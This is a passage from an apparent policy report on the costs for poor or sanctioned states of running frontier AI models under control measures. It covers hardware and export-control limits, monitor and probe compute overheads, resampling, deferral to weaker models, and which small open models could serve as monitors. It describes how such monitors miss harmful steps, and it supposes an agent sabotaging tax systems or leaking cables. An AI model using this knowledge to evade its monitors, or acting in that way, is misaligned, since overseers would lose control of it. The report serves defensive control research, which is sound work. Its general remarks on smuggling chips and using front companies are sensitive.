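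Programs of this kind also run on an ordinary desktop computer. The logs come from the group's attack servers, so they are weak evidence of what hardware North Korea has at home, but they show that a state hacking group can run a downloaded model without its developer's help. There is no public evidence of a North Korean machine that could hold DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the reported prices, eight accelerators would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, a small fraction of the $400 million or more that, according to the defector, goes into cyber operations each year.

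Less is known about Iran. It is not publicly known whether Iranian agencies already own eight modern accelerators or several hundred. Iran falls under the same American embargo rules, and the new licence requirement for the Emirates could make chips harder to obtain from across the Gulf.

### Rented machines

Renting avoids the purchase price and most of the maintenance. SemiAnalysis puts the rental price of a B300 at $2.26 an hour. At that rate, eight accelerators would cost about $158,000 for a full year, and 256 would cost about $5 million. But the poorest countries barely use this market. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87 per cent of the world's cloud exports, and that low-income countries bought almost none of those US exports in 2023.

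The November rule also covers rental, but mainly large-scale rental. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from embargoed countries or Macau. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Eight accelerators would be about 1 per cent of that limit, and 256 would be about a third. The limit applies to linked data centres taken together, so a small tenant could push a provider over it if the provider already served many others from embargoed countries.

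A data centre operator that buys chips specially for such a customer faces a stricter test. According to Holland & Knight, the Commerce Department holds that a licence is needed whenever an entity from an embargoed country will use more than half of a data centre's computing power, even remotely. On that reading, a server room set up abroad for one Iranian agency would need a licence, however small it was. Morrison Foerster calls some of the department's claims about earlier arrangements of this kind "contestable".

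Providers will also ask customers more about who owns and controls them. If a data centre does not give its supplier enough of this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. A front company might still get through, and a state agency from Iran or North Korea would need one anyway, because separate American sanctions already bar most business with both countries.

Renting also requires copying all of the model's weights onto a machine that somebody else controls. Staff who control the machine may be able to copy the weights, read the prompts and answers, or switch the model off. Some recent accelerators can encrypt data while they process it, which makes copying harder. But the renter needs specialists to check that this protection is working, and the provider can still shut the model off.

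The consequences of renting hardware abroad depend on how the state got its model. A ministry running an openly released model has no secret weights to lose, although its tax records and diplomatic cables would still be stored in a foreign data centre. A state with a stolen model risks much more, since the data centre's operator could recognise the model and alert its developer. That gives the state a strong reason to keep the model on its own hardware, however slow.

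### Electricity, cooling and repairs

Small systems avoid the longest delay that large ones face, which is the wait for electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major data centre takes between 22 months (in the United Arab Emirates) and 42 months (in Germany) to start up, and treat the wait for electricity as the most important factor in its economics. A single server can run on an existing office building's power supply. A few hundred accelerators need about half a megawatt, which may require a new connection or a set of generators.

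The price of electricity matters less than its reliability. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing equipment in AI data centres loses about seven times as much value each year as the electricity costs. But if the power fails, the server stops, and engineers have to reload hundreds of gigabytes of weights and work out where the agent was in its task. A ministry in a city with frequent power cuts needs batteries and a generator before it can trust the model with anything urgent.

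Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. An eight-accelerator machine gives off as much heat as eight 2-kilowatt heaters, and removing that heat takes more electricity. Ordinary air conditioning may be enough for one server, but larger installations often need liquid cooling and floors strong enough for heavy racks.

One broken accelerator can stop the whole model, because each holds part of the weights. If one of eight H200s fails, the remaining seven have 987 GB of memory, only 94 GB more than DeepSeek V4 Pro's checkpoint, and the usual software set-up is configured for eight. A lawful buyer can call the manufacturer, but a state that smuggled its chips probably cannot, and would need to smuggle spares as well. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say such equipment is normally replaced every three to six years, but a state with no assured supply might have to keep its machines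 running much longer.

The shortage of memory chips in 2026 made replacements harder to find. Accelerators, servers and home computers all use memory from a few manufacturers, mainly Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, according to the World Bank. The shortage is a particular problem for anyone building a slow machine, because such a machine depends on ordinary memory. Good figures on what poor governments paid or how long they waited do not seem to be available.

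### Engineers

An owner also has to manage software, backups and recovery from failures, which a cloud provider would otherwise handle. The World Bank lists a lack of cloud expertise among the barriers to building computing capacity in poorer countries.

Countries that train specialists can still lose them. Professor Nicolás Wolovick runs one of Argentina's most advanced AI computing centres, but TechRepublic reports that his best students routinely leave for the United States or Europe, where they can use better machines. A ministry with one server has even less computing power to offer ambitious engineers.

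A state can sometimes assign people to the work, as North Korea does with its hackers. Yet the Kimsuky logs contained saved blog posts in Korean on how to use language models in ordinary programs, and Genians judged that the group was still acquiring knowledge. People at that level may be able to install a model and get answers from it. Finding a wrong setting that corrupts its output without an obvious error takes more experience, and judging whether another model is fit to monitor it is a separate skill. In a team of five, the same people would have to do all of this and maintain the server's cooling.

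### Three typical operators

These limits suggest three sizes of operator. The examples for the two larger sizes use the H200, and the power figures are rough estimates for the computing equipment alone.

| Operator | Hardware | Total memory | What it can run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow machine | One or two consumer graphics cards, with most of the model in ordinary memory or on drives | 768 GB to 1 TB | A compressed Kimi K2.5 or Kimi K3 at 3 to 4 tokens per second | 1 kW |
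| Single server | Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | One copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 kW |
| Small cluster | 256 H200s in 32 servers | About 36,100 GB | Up to 32 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro or 16 of Kimi K3 | 500 kW |

Almost any government could build the slow machine. Its parts are common consumer goods or second-hand equipment, and Tiny Corp's ready-made computer costs $30,000. A sanctioned state could bring the parts in with other electronics, and one skilled hobbyist could assemble them. The machine suits an agency that has obtained secret weights and will not let them leave the building.

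A poor state that can buy lawfully can obtain the single server, and a sanctioned one with a good smuggling network probably can too. The server runs a strong model at a useful speed, but it has little spare memory and no backup if an accelerator fails.

A small cluster usually needs a government budget and either a lawful supplier or a patron, because 256 modern accelerators are hard to hide and costly to replace. Each copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro can run on one server, so ordinary network links are enough. Each copy of Kimi K3 needs two servers with fast connections between them, and C4ADS notes that the United States also controls exports of such networking equipment. The cluster is still tiny by international standards. Prabhakar and colleagues list one public Japanese system with 6,128 H200s, 24 times as many. An operator of this size has spare computing power but still counts as low-capacity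 if it has only a handful of specialists and no institute to test its models.

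## What monitoring, fallback and repeated sampling cost in computation

A monitor that fits into memory still takes computing time, and so does generating each extra version of a step. An operator can estimate the monitor's share from the active parameter counts of the main model and the monitor, which developers of open models publish.

### Operations per token

For each token it reads or writes, a language model performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses this approximation to work out what it costs companies to run their models. By this count, Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, needs about 208 billion operations per token, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 49 billion, needs about 98 billion. A dense monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion.

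Let a be the active parameters of the main model and m those of the monitor. Suppose the monitor reads every token of the main model's work once, and writes w tokens of its own for each token it reads. For every 2a operations of main work, the monitor then performs 2m(1 + w), so

overhead = (m/a)(1 + w)

A monitor that only returns a score writes almost nothing, and w is close to zero. One that explains its verdict costs more:

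| Tokens written per token read (w) | 8-billion monitor beside Kimi K3 | 8-billion monitor beside DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 24% |
| 1 | 15% | 33% |

The monitor does the same amount of work in both columns. It looks cheaper beside Kimi K3 only because Kimi K3 does more.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports token counts for filters that reason in writing before they decide, measured on 1,000 exchanges between users and Claude. The filter for prompts read 19,323 tokens on average and wrote 233, which makes w about 0.01. The filter for answers read 607 and wrote 250, which makes w 0.41. For the tax-office agent, which reads 2,000 new tokens and writes 1,000 at each step, a 250-token verdict gives a w of 0.08 and raises the overhead beside DeepSeek V4 Pro from 16 to 18 per cent.

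### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the monitor reads each token once, which requires it to keep its own working cache for every task in progress. If it discards the cache and rereads the whole log at each of 50 steps, it reads about 3.8 million tokens instead of 150,000. The small monitor's overhead then rises from 16 to more than 400 per cent of the arithmetic done by DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model it is checking.

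Long logs take more computation than the two-operation rule implies, even with the cache. The rule leaves out attention, the process by which a model compares each new token with the earlier ones. Attention takes little computation for short texts, but the amount grows with length. A common 8-billion-parameter design has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers. After about 30,000 tokens, attention in such a model takes as many operations for each new token as everything else combined. Over a log of 150,000 tokens, the total is about three and a half times the simple count, which would raise the 16 per cent figure to more than 50 per cent.

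Newer designs reduce this computation. According to vLLM, DeepSeek V4 Pro needs 27 per cent as many operations per token as the earlier V3.2 for a text of a million tokens. A ministry that pairs a new main model with an older monitor may find that the monitor has trouble processing logs that the main model handles easily. The engineers could show the monitor only the last few thousand tokens, but it would then miss anything that looks harmless in one step but suspicious over twenty.

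Operation counts are also a poor guide to delay. If the monitor must approve each step, the agent has to wait. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook, lists Nvidia's A100, an older accelerator, at 312 trillion operations and 2,000 GB of memory reads per second. At those speeds, an 8-billion-parameter monitor with 16-bit weights could read 3,000 tokens in under a fifth of a second and write a 250-token verdict in about two seconds. Real software is slower, but a delay of several seconds would be tolerable for most office work.

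The monitor can therefore run on a separate, older chip. Just one of the four A100s in the Chinese contract that C4ADS found has ample room for a monitor of this size.

Reviewing alarms takes staff time, which counts of computing operations do not include. If the agent takes 1,000 steps a day and the monitor flags 2 per cent of them, someone has to examine 20 steps. At 15 minutes each, that is five hours' work a day for one of the ministry's few engineers.

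### Published overheads

AI companies already run automated checks on large amounts of traffic, and some have published how much computation they use. Most of these checks are misuse filters, which screen for requests for help with something dangerous, such as making chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues put the computing overhead of Anthropic's first such system at 23.7 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that figure in money. They counted the tokens that the filters and the guarded model would process, then multiplied them by Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic then charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for the guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 80 cents per million tokens read for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller model behind the filters. With the average lengths given above, those prices give an overhead of 23.8 per cent, close enough to their figure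 to confirm the method. However, prices include a profit margin and may not be proportional to the number of operations.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 system adds roughly 1 per cent to computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail for a rough check. The team first built a stronger filter that used about 50 per cent more computation than the original system, then cut that filter's computation by a factor of more than 40. The original system added 23.7 per cent, so the new one should add about 0.9 per cent. The check is rough because the 1 per cent figure refers to traffic on Claude Opus 4, which takes more computation to run, so a filter that uses a fixed amount adds a smaller percentage.

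Much of the saving came from using less computation to check most of the traffic. In an intermediate version, a small filter checked everything and passed about 10 per cent to a filter that needed three times as much computation. This arrangement, together with more efficient software and newer models, reduced computation by a factor of 5.4. Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the small filter with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model has already produced internally. The probe adds almost no arithmetic, and the system's computation fell by another factor of eight.

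A ministry could copy the two-stage arrangement. If a 1-billion-parameter model running alongside DeepSeek V4 Pro read everything and passed a tenth of it to the 8-billion-parameter monitor, the overhead would be (1 + 0.8)/49, or about 4 per cent instead of 16. But the larger monitor never receives a step that the smaller one wrongly lets through, so the operator needs evidence of how well both perform.

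Anyone who holds a model's weights can read the internal activations that a probe needs. Training the probe requires labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, and people who know how to use them. Engineers would probably have to retrain it for each new main model, and perhaps after heavily compressing an existing one.

Google has built a similar cascade for its Gemini models. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the computation it needs depends on how many doubtful cases the probe passes to a language model. *Exstill* (2026) reports second-hand that the probe passes on about 8 per cent of cases and that the system uses roughly a fiftieth of the computation needed to run the language model on everything. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if the doubtful cases were of average length, the language model alone would use about a twelfth of that computation.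 The doubtful cases may have been much shorter, or the two figures may come from different tests.

Misuse filters are an imperfect comparison for a trusted monitor because their task is narrower. A filter can often recognise a request for a nerve agent from the text alone. A monitor needs more context to judge whether a change to a government network is sabotage, including what the official asked for, what the agent did earlier and what the command will do. It therefore has to process more text and probably has to be a more capable model. A probe also depends on the internal workings of the model that the operator does not trust.

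OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that is closer to what the ministry needs. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour by the company's own models. Small detectors run on every token and pass suspicious activity to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20 per cent would be enough to run a monitor with about 10 billion active parameters that reads every token but generates no text.

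The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not reveal what share of its total computing it monitors. In September the company extended the system to cover outside customers whenever they use GPT-6 Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for this but gives no number. For a ministry's budget, 20 per cent is a more sensible starting point than Anthropic's 1 per cent, which took a specialist team and a probe to achieve.

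### Resampling

Each extra version of a step uses the main model again, so k versions take about k times as much generation. The model does not always have to repeat its reading, because all the versions start from the same text and can share its cache. If a step involves r tokens of new reading and g tokens of writing, then

extra work = (k − 1)g / (r + g)

For the tax-office agent, generating three versions of every step would increase the arithmetic by 67 per cent, about four times the overhead of the 8-billion-parameter monitor beside DeepSeek V4 Pro. Five versions would increase it by 133 per cent. If the software cannot share the cache, three versions require three times as much arithmetic as one, including the arithmetic for reading.

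The computation required also rises with the amount of reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro can write out its reasoning before it acts, and vLLM's guide advises operators to allow up to 384,000 output tokens at the higher effort levels. When a model writes far more than it reads, generating three versions takes nearly three times as much computation as generating one, even with a shared cache.

A person or a model also has to compare the versions. If the 8-billion-parameter monitor reads all three, it processes 5,000 tokens per step instead of 3,000, and its overhead relative to DeepSeek V4 Pro rises from 16 to 27 per cent.

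Resampling adds little computation when the operator saves it for a few steps. Generating three versions of one step in every 20 would add about 3 per cent to the agent's arithmetic. A simple program could pick out these steps with a rule, such as selecting any command that deletes records or changes who has access to a server. The rule will miss harmful steps that its author did not foresee.

### Parallel versions on a lightly loaded server

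A server with few users has idle arithmetic because it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. If it writes several texts at once, it can use each weight for all of them before fetching the next. Erdil expresses this for a dense model and short texts as

time per token = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes that each one occupies, b the number of texts in progress, B the bytes the accelerator can read per second and C the operations it can perform per second. Only the calculation term contains b. Until that term becomes the larger one, adding another text costs no extra time. With 16-bit weights on an A100, this happens at about 156 texts.

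*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a dense model with 70 billion parameters running on four accelerators. It takes 9 seconds to generate one answer of 512 tokens and 15 seconds to generate 32 answers together, so generating three answers instead of one would add little time. Sharing a machine also lowers costs for renters. In SemiAnalysis's tests of Kimi K3 on the B300, the cost per million tokens falls from 31 cents to 8 cents as more users share the machine.

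Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are sparse (mixture-of-experts) models, which reduces the saving. In a dense model every version needs the same weights, but in a sparse one, versions that have begun to differ will often need different experts. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) explains that, at moderate loads, the time a layer takes grows in line with the number of distinct experts in use. *XShare* (2026) reports that 32 tokens processed together used 62 per cent of all experts, and 64 used 95 per cent. *ELMoE-3D* (2026) describes the resulting memory traffic as a severe bottleneck on private servers with limited memory.

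The effect on Kimi K3 can be estimated from its checkpoint, in which the experts take up 1,446 GB and the other 115 GB or so serves every token. If each version picked its 16 of the 896 experts in a layer at random, the machine would have to read the following amounts to write one token of every version:

| Versions written together | Experts in use per layer | Data read | Time compared with one version |
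|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 141 GB | 1 |
| 3 | 47 | 191 GB | 1.4 |
| 8 | 120 | 309 GB | 2.2 |
| 32 | 393 | 749 GB | 5.3 |

The 141 GB for one version is well above the earlier minimum of 55 GB, which assumed four bits for every parameter. Moonshot appears to store the parts outside the experts at higher precision. All versions share those parts, so writing three versions together takes about 40 per cent longer than writing one. A dense model would take almost no extra time, while writing the three versions one after another would take 200 per cent longer.

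On the 16 H200s described in the Hugging Face report, running 54 requests at once slowed each request about sixfold, close to the sevenfold slowdown that the same calculation predicts. The agreement may be partly luck, because something besides memory traffic was limiting speed. Those accelerators can read about 77,000 GB per second, enough for some 500 tokens per second on a single request, but they produced only 16.8.

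The estimate may also be too pessimistic for small numbers of versions. Versions of the same step have the same subject, so they probably share more experts than they would if experts were chosen at random. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) tested a related case, in which a model checks several drafted tokens of one text together. Counting the bytes of the experts in use made the checking look less efficient than it was, especially in a model with many small experts.

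Drafting tokens ahead uses the same idle computing capacity as generating extra versions of an answer. The add-on in the current DeepSeek V4 Pro drafts seven tokens ahead in vLLM's standard set-up, and a server generating three versions would check three sets of these drafts at once. The savings from the two methods therefore overlap, and the engineers may have to choose between faster answers and more versions.

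Very slow machines reach a limit on parallel sampling much sooner. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-235B, a sparse open model, with its experts stored on a solid-state drive. The machine wrote 0.44 tokens per second when producing one text. Total output rose with up to eight texts at once, but with 32 it fell to 0.087 tokens per second because the operating system kept discarding and reloading data. An operator with such a machine could try three versions in parallel, but 30 would probably not work.

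### Deferral

Handing a step to a smaller model usually saves computation. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, the smaller relative of V4 Pro, has 13 billion active parameters. It needs 27 per cent as many operations per token as V4 Pro and an eighth as many as Kimi K3. If the monitor has rejected a version from V4 Pro, the computation used to write that version adds to the total, but having V4 Flash write the replacement still takes less computation than asking V4 Pro to try again.

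If the ministry's agent hands over step 40 of 50, the smaller fallback model must first read about 117,000 tokens of history, which takes roughly a fifth of the computation that V4 Pro needs for the whole task. This extra work disappears if the same trusted model has monitored the task from the start, because it has already read the history and may still have it in its cache. That is a good reason to use one trusted model for both jobs, although monitoring with a model the size of V4 Flash takes 27 per cent as much computation as V4 Pro does, instead of 16 per cent.

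Memory is the greater difficulty, and a single server is a tight fit for a model the size of V4 Flash. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters (DeepSeek's model card says 285 billion). V4 Pro takes up 0.54 to 0.56 bytes per parameter, depending on the version. At the same rate, V4 Flash would need 154 to 159 GB.

Eight H200s can hold the weights of both models, but the pair is unlikely to be usable. V4 Pro's weights leave about 235 GB free, which is enough for the second model's weights. After those are loaded and vLLM's usual reserve of 56 GB is set aside, 20 to 25 GB remains, or about 3 GB per accelerator. Both models' caches and the duplicate copies of V4 Pro's non-expert parts would have to fit in this space. If the higher figure of 960 GB for V4 Pro's checkpoint is right, memory runs out before the server processes any input.

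The engineers could keep the fallback model on fast drives or in the server's ordinary memory, because they would need it only occasionally. Generating each token with V4 Flash requires reading at least 7 GB. The solid-state drive tested in *Cacheable by Design?* delivered about 2.4 GB per second. At that speed, each token would take about three seconds, and a step of 1,000 tokens would take about 50 minutes. Ordinary memory would be faster. Accelerators with enough memory for both models would avoid this delay. Eight MI355Xs could hold both with more than 1,200 GB to spare.

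A fallback model also has to be able to do the step, which the operation count does not measure. The preview and current versions of V4 Pro need almost the same computation per token, yet the current one is far better at coding. If the fallback model cannot repair the tax program, deferring the repair to it produces a bad repair or none, and the engineers have to do the work.

### Spare capacity for the three operators

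How much a safeguard reduces the main work depends on how busy the machine is. On an idle server, the extra computation uses electricity and adds some delay, but on a full one it displaces the main work, so the only spare capacity is work that the operator is willing to give up. If a safeguard adds an overhead h, a full machine completes 1/(1 + h) as much of the main work as before. An overhead of 16 per cent therefore reduces the main work by 14 per cent, and one of 67 per cent reduces it by 40 per cent.

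The following table applies this to the three typical operators, using the tax-office agent as the workload. The slow machine runs the 865 GB version of Kimi K3, and the other two run DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Operator | 8-billion monitor reading everything | Fallback model the size of V4 Flash | Three versions of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow machine | Seconds per seven-minute step; about 8 GB of graphics memory | About 155 GB more memory or drive space; runs faster than the main model | A six-hour task takes up to 15 hours |
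| Single server | 14% less main work when full | Weights fit, with almost no room for caches | 40% less main work when full; a smaller loss with few users |
| Small cluster | Five of 32 servers when all are full | One server, leaving 31 for main work | The output of about 19 servers instead of 32 |

The slow machine can run a monitor easily because its main model spends most of its time waiting for memory. At eight bits per parameter, the monitor needs 8 GB, a third of the memory on a single RTX 3090. The main model can't use that graphics memory to run faster, so the agent may slow down a little.

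The single server's spare time comes mostly at night. After the tax office closes, the engineers could unload DeepSeek V4 Pro, load a larger trusted model and have it read the day's logs. This would take no computing time from the main work, and the monitor could be much better than the one that fits beside V4 Pro during the day. But it would find a harmful command hours after the agent had carried it out, which may be soon enough to correct a faulty tax calculation but too late to stop cables that the agent has already sent abroad.

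## Which weaker models a state could obtain

A ministry with enough spare computing power to run a monitor can download a weaker model within a day. Hugging Face alone hosts more than three million public models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, and many of them run on a single graphics card. It is much harder to find one that can understand a frontier model's work and is still weak enough that its weakness is a reason to trust it.

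### Downloads, licences and sanctions

Gemma 4 31B, an open model that Google released in April 2026, takes up about 17.5 GB when compressed to four bits per parameter. It downloads in about four hours over a slow 10-megabit connection, compared with more than eight days for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The file fits on a cheap memory stick, so one government can hand it to another. The model can then run without an internet connection or an account, and without the developer knowing.

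Licences rarely stop a state from using a weaker model. Google, Meta and Alibaba have all published small models under the Apache 2.0 licence this year, and DeepSeek uses the MIT licence. Both let anyone use, change and redistribute the files under light conditions. Some larger models have more restrictive licences, including Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. But a government that has stolen its main model is unlikely to worry about its monitor's licence, and such terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

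Sanctions can require an American platform to block users from an embargoed country, but other sites host the same files. GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, has a copy of Google DeepMind's *gemma-4-E4B-it* that updates in real time, and Alibaba posts its models on ModelScope, a Chinese platform. The Kimsuky logs show that North Korean hackers already run open models. Sanctions hinder downloads less than they hinder hiring consultants, signing support contracts or renting machines for training. A ministry that downloads a model from a mirror should compare the file's checksum, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one the developer published, in case someone has altered the model.

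### Current small models

The table below draws on model cards from Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, Google's memory guide, ApX's *Qwen 3.8 27B* and The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). The memory figures are for weights stored at roughly four bits each and mostly exclude the working cache.

| Model | Parameters | Memory | Licence | Languages | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
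| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion | 2.9 GB | Apache 2.0 | Over 35 supported, over 140 in training | Writing, chat, summaries and research, on devices as small as a phone |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25.2 billion (3.8 billion active) | 14.4 GB | Apache 2.0 | As above | As above, on a desktop computer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 billion | 17.5 GB | Apache 2.0 | As above | As above, on a desktop computer or server |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 17 GB with a short text | Apache 2.0 | Unclear | General work with text and images |
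| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Under 20 GB | Apache 2.0 | Over 100 in training | Coding and agents on a personal computer |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 285 billion (13 billion active) | About 155 GB | MIT | None listed | Everyday questions and general agent tasks |

Neither Google nor DeepSeek mentions reviewing another model's actions among the intended uses, though Google calls its list incomplete.

All of these except V4 Flash fit on one RTX 3090, which has 24 GB, but the cache for a long log may not. ApX estimates that Qwen3.8-27B needs 256 KB of cache per token, so the tax-office agent's 150,000-token log would need almost 40 GB. Computation also varies between models of similar size. Gemma 4 26B A4B would add about 8 per cent to DeepSeek V4 Pro's computation if it read everything, and the dense 31B version would add about 63 per cent.

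Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, has 26.4 billion parameters and takes up about 20 GB. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the model passes each token through its middle layers three times, so that it can reason more while writing less. Thinking Machines acknowledges that this "matters for monitoring". If the ministry used such a model as its monitor, an engineer checking why it had cleared a command would have less written reasoning to examine.

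### Older general models

Old models remain available after new ones arrive. Google still offers the first three generations of Gemma for download. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-model use, finds that American models stay relatively popular long after release. news.baeke.info's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that by August no model from 2026 had entered Hugging Face's 25 most downloaded. Long use gives outsiders time to find a model's faults, which helps a ministry that cannot look for them itself.

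The price is competence. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 3 27B, from the previous generation, alongside the current models:

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 26B A4B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.1% | 44.0% | 77.1% | 80.0% |
| Agent tasks (Tau2) | 16.2% | 24.5% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Finding details in 128,000 tokens (MRCR) | 13.5% | 19.1% | 44.1% | 66.4% |
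| Knowledge questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 70.7% | 67.4% | 86.3% | 88.4% |

Gemma 3 answered without writing out its reasoning, which probably explains part of the gap. Even so, a current model with a fifth of its parameters does better on three of the four tests. The third row matters most for a monitor that has to read a long log. Gemma 3 does poorly there, and the 26B A4B version, which takes little compute to run, is well behind the 31B.

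### Safety classifiers

Some open models are built only to classify text. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, has 8 billion parameters and needs about 16 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter. It labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe using a list of hazards such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. It supports eight languages, and Meta releases it under its own licence.

A ready-made content classifier would be a poor monitor because it has the same narrow task as the misuse filters that AI companies run. Suppose the agent copies last year's tax records to another server. That is routine if the official asked for a backup and the ministry owns the server, but theft if neither is true. The classifier would probably pass the command in both cases because it contains nothing violent or hateful. It might also flag a diplomatic cable about a massacre, which is the sort of document the minister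 wants summarised. Llama Guard 3 has a category for abusing code interpreters, but it covers overt attacks such as breaking out of a sandbox.

Other specialised models are better suited to the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies the operator's written policy, so the engineers could write rules about deleting records or changing access rights. But it is adapted from a general model, and the engineers would need the same evidence for trusting it. Cisco has released open models called Antares that search code for security vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. They might find a security hole in the agent's repair to the tax program, but they could miss other faults, such as code that pays every tenth refund into the wrong account.

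### Training or adapting a model

A state that trained its own monitor would know what went into it, but most low-capacity operators lack the computing power to do so. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025. If each H200 sustained 400 trillion operations per second, the 256-accelerator cluster would need about 18 months to do the same amount of training, and the single server would need almost 50 years.

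The cluster could train a smaller model. A model with 8 billion parameters would take about 12 weeks to train on 15 trillion tokens, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The ministry would also have to gather the data, write or adapt the training software and recover from crashes, and the result would probably be worse than a model it could have downloaded for free.

Adapting an existing model takes far less than training one from scratch. Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released a family of small open models called Olmicro in December 2026. These are base models, which have learned to continue text but still need training to follow instructions. The engineers could use the ministry's own logs to train one to judge commands, though they are unlikely to have many examples of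 real sabotage.

Even fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, strains a small server. Google warns that it needs "drastically" more memory than running the model. A common method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or some 490 GB for Gemma 4 31B, so the ministry would have to shut down DeepSeek V4 Pro during the training. Methods that train only a small add-on need much less memory. But any fine-tuning can do unintended damage. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and that standard tests often miss the change.

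### The state's own languages

Network commands look the same in every country, but officials' requests, code comments and tax form names differ. A monitor that misreads a request cannot tell whether a command fits it.

Google's results in the last row of the table above come from MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions translated into 14 languages. Gemma 4 31B gets about 12 per cent of them wrong and E2B about 33 per cent, so a ministry that picks the smallest model to save memory gets almost three times as many errors. The older Gemma 3 27B gets 29 per cent wrong.

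Those averages can hide much worse results in particular languages. The 14 languages include Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Yoruba, but not Persian, Haitian Creole or Tigrinya, which is widely spoken in Eritrea. The number of languages in the training data is a poor substitute for a test, since a model may have seen only a little text in many of them. Google lists over 140 languages in training but promises support for only about 35. For Qwen, the list of languages is unclear, and a user on Hugging Face asked whether an official list existed.

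The ministry could have its officials write requests in English or French. Machine-translating requests from the local language is riskier. If the frontier model translates them, the monitor receives each request only in the words of the model it is supposed to check. If the monitor translates them, its weakness in the local language is still a problem.

### How far a monitor would lag behind

On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

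*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, but reviewing changes to a network requires some of the same knowledge as attacking one, so the cyber figure is probably the better guide for that part of the ministry's work.

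A gap of a few months between open and closed models can mean a large difference in ability, because closed models improved sharply in April 2026. AISI did not claim that open models would repeat that jump. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months. The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models.

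All these comparisons use the strongest open models, and the ministry may not have room to run one alongside its main model. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch said the lag in real use might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. A ministry with a newly stolen closed model should therefore expect its monitor to be at least half a year behind. But the stolen model does not improve, so if these gaps hold, an open model of equal ability will be available within months of the theft, and one that fits on a single card perhaps a year after it.

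### Competence and weakness

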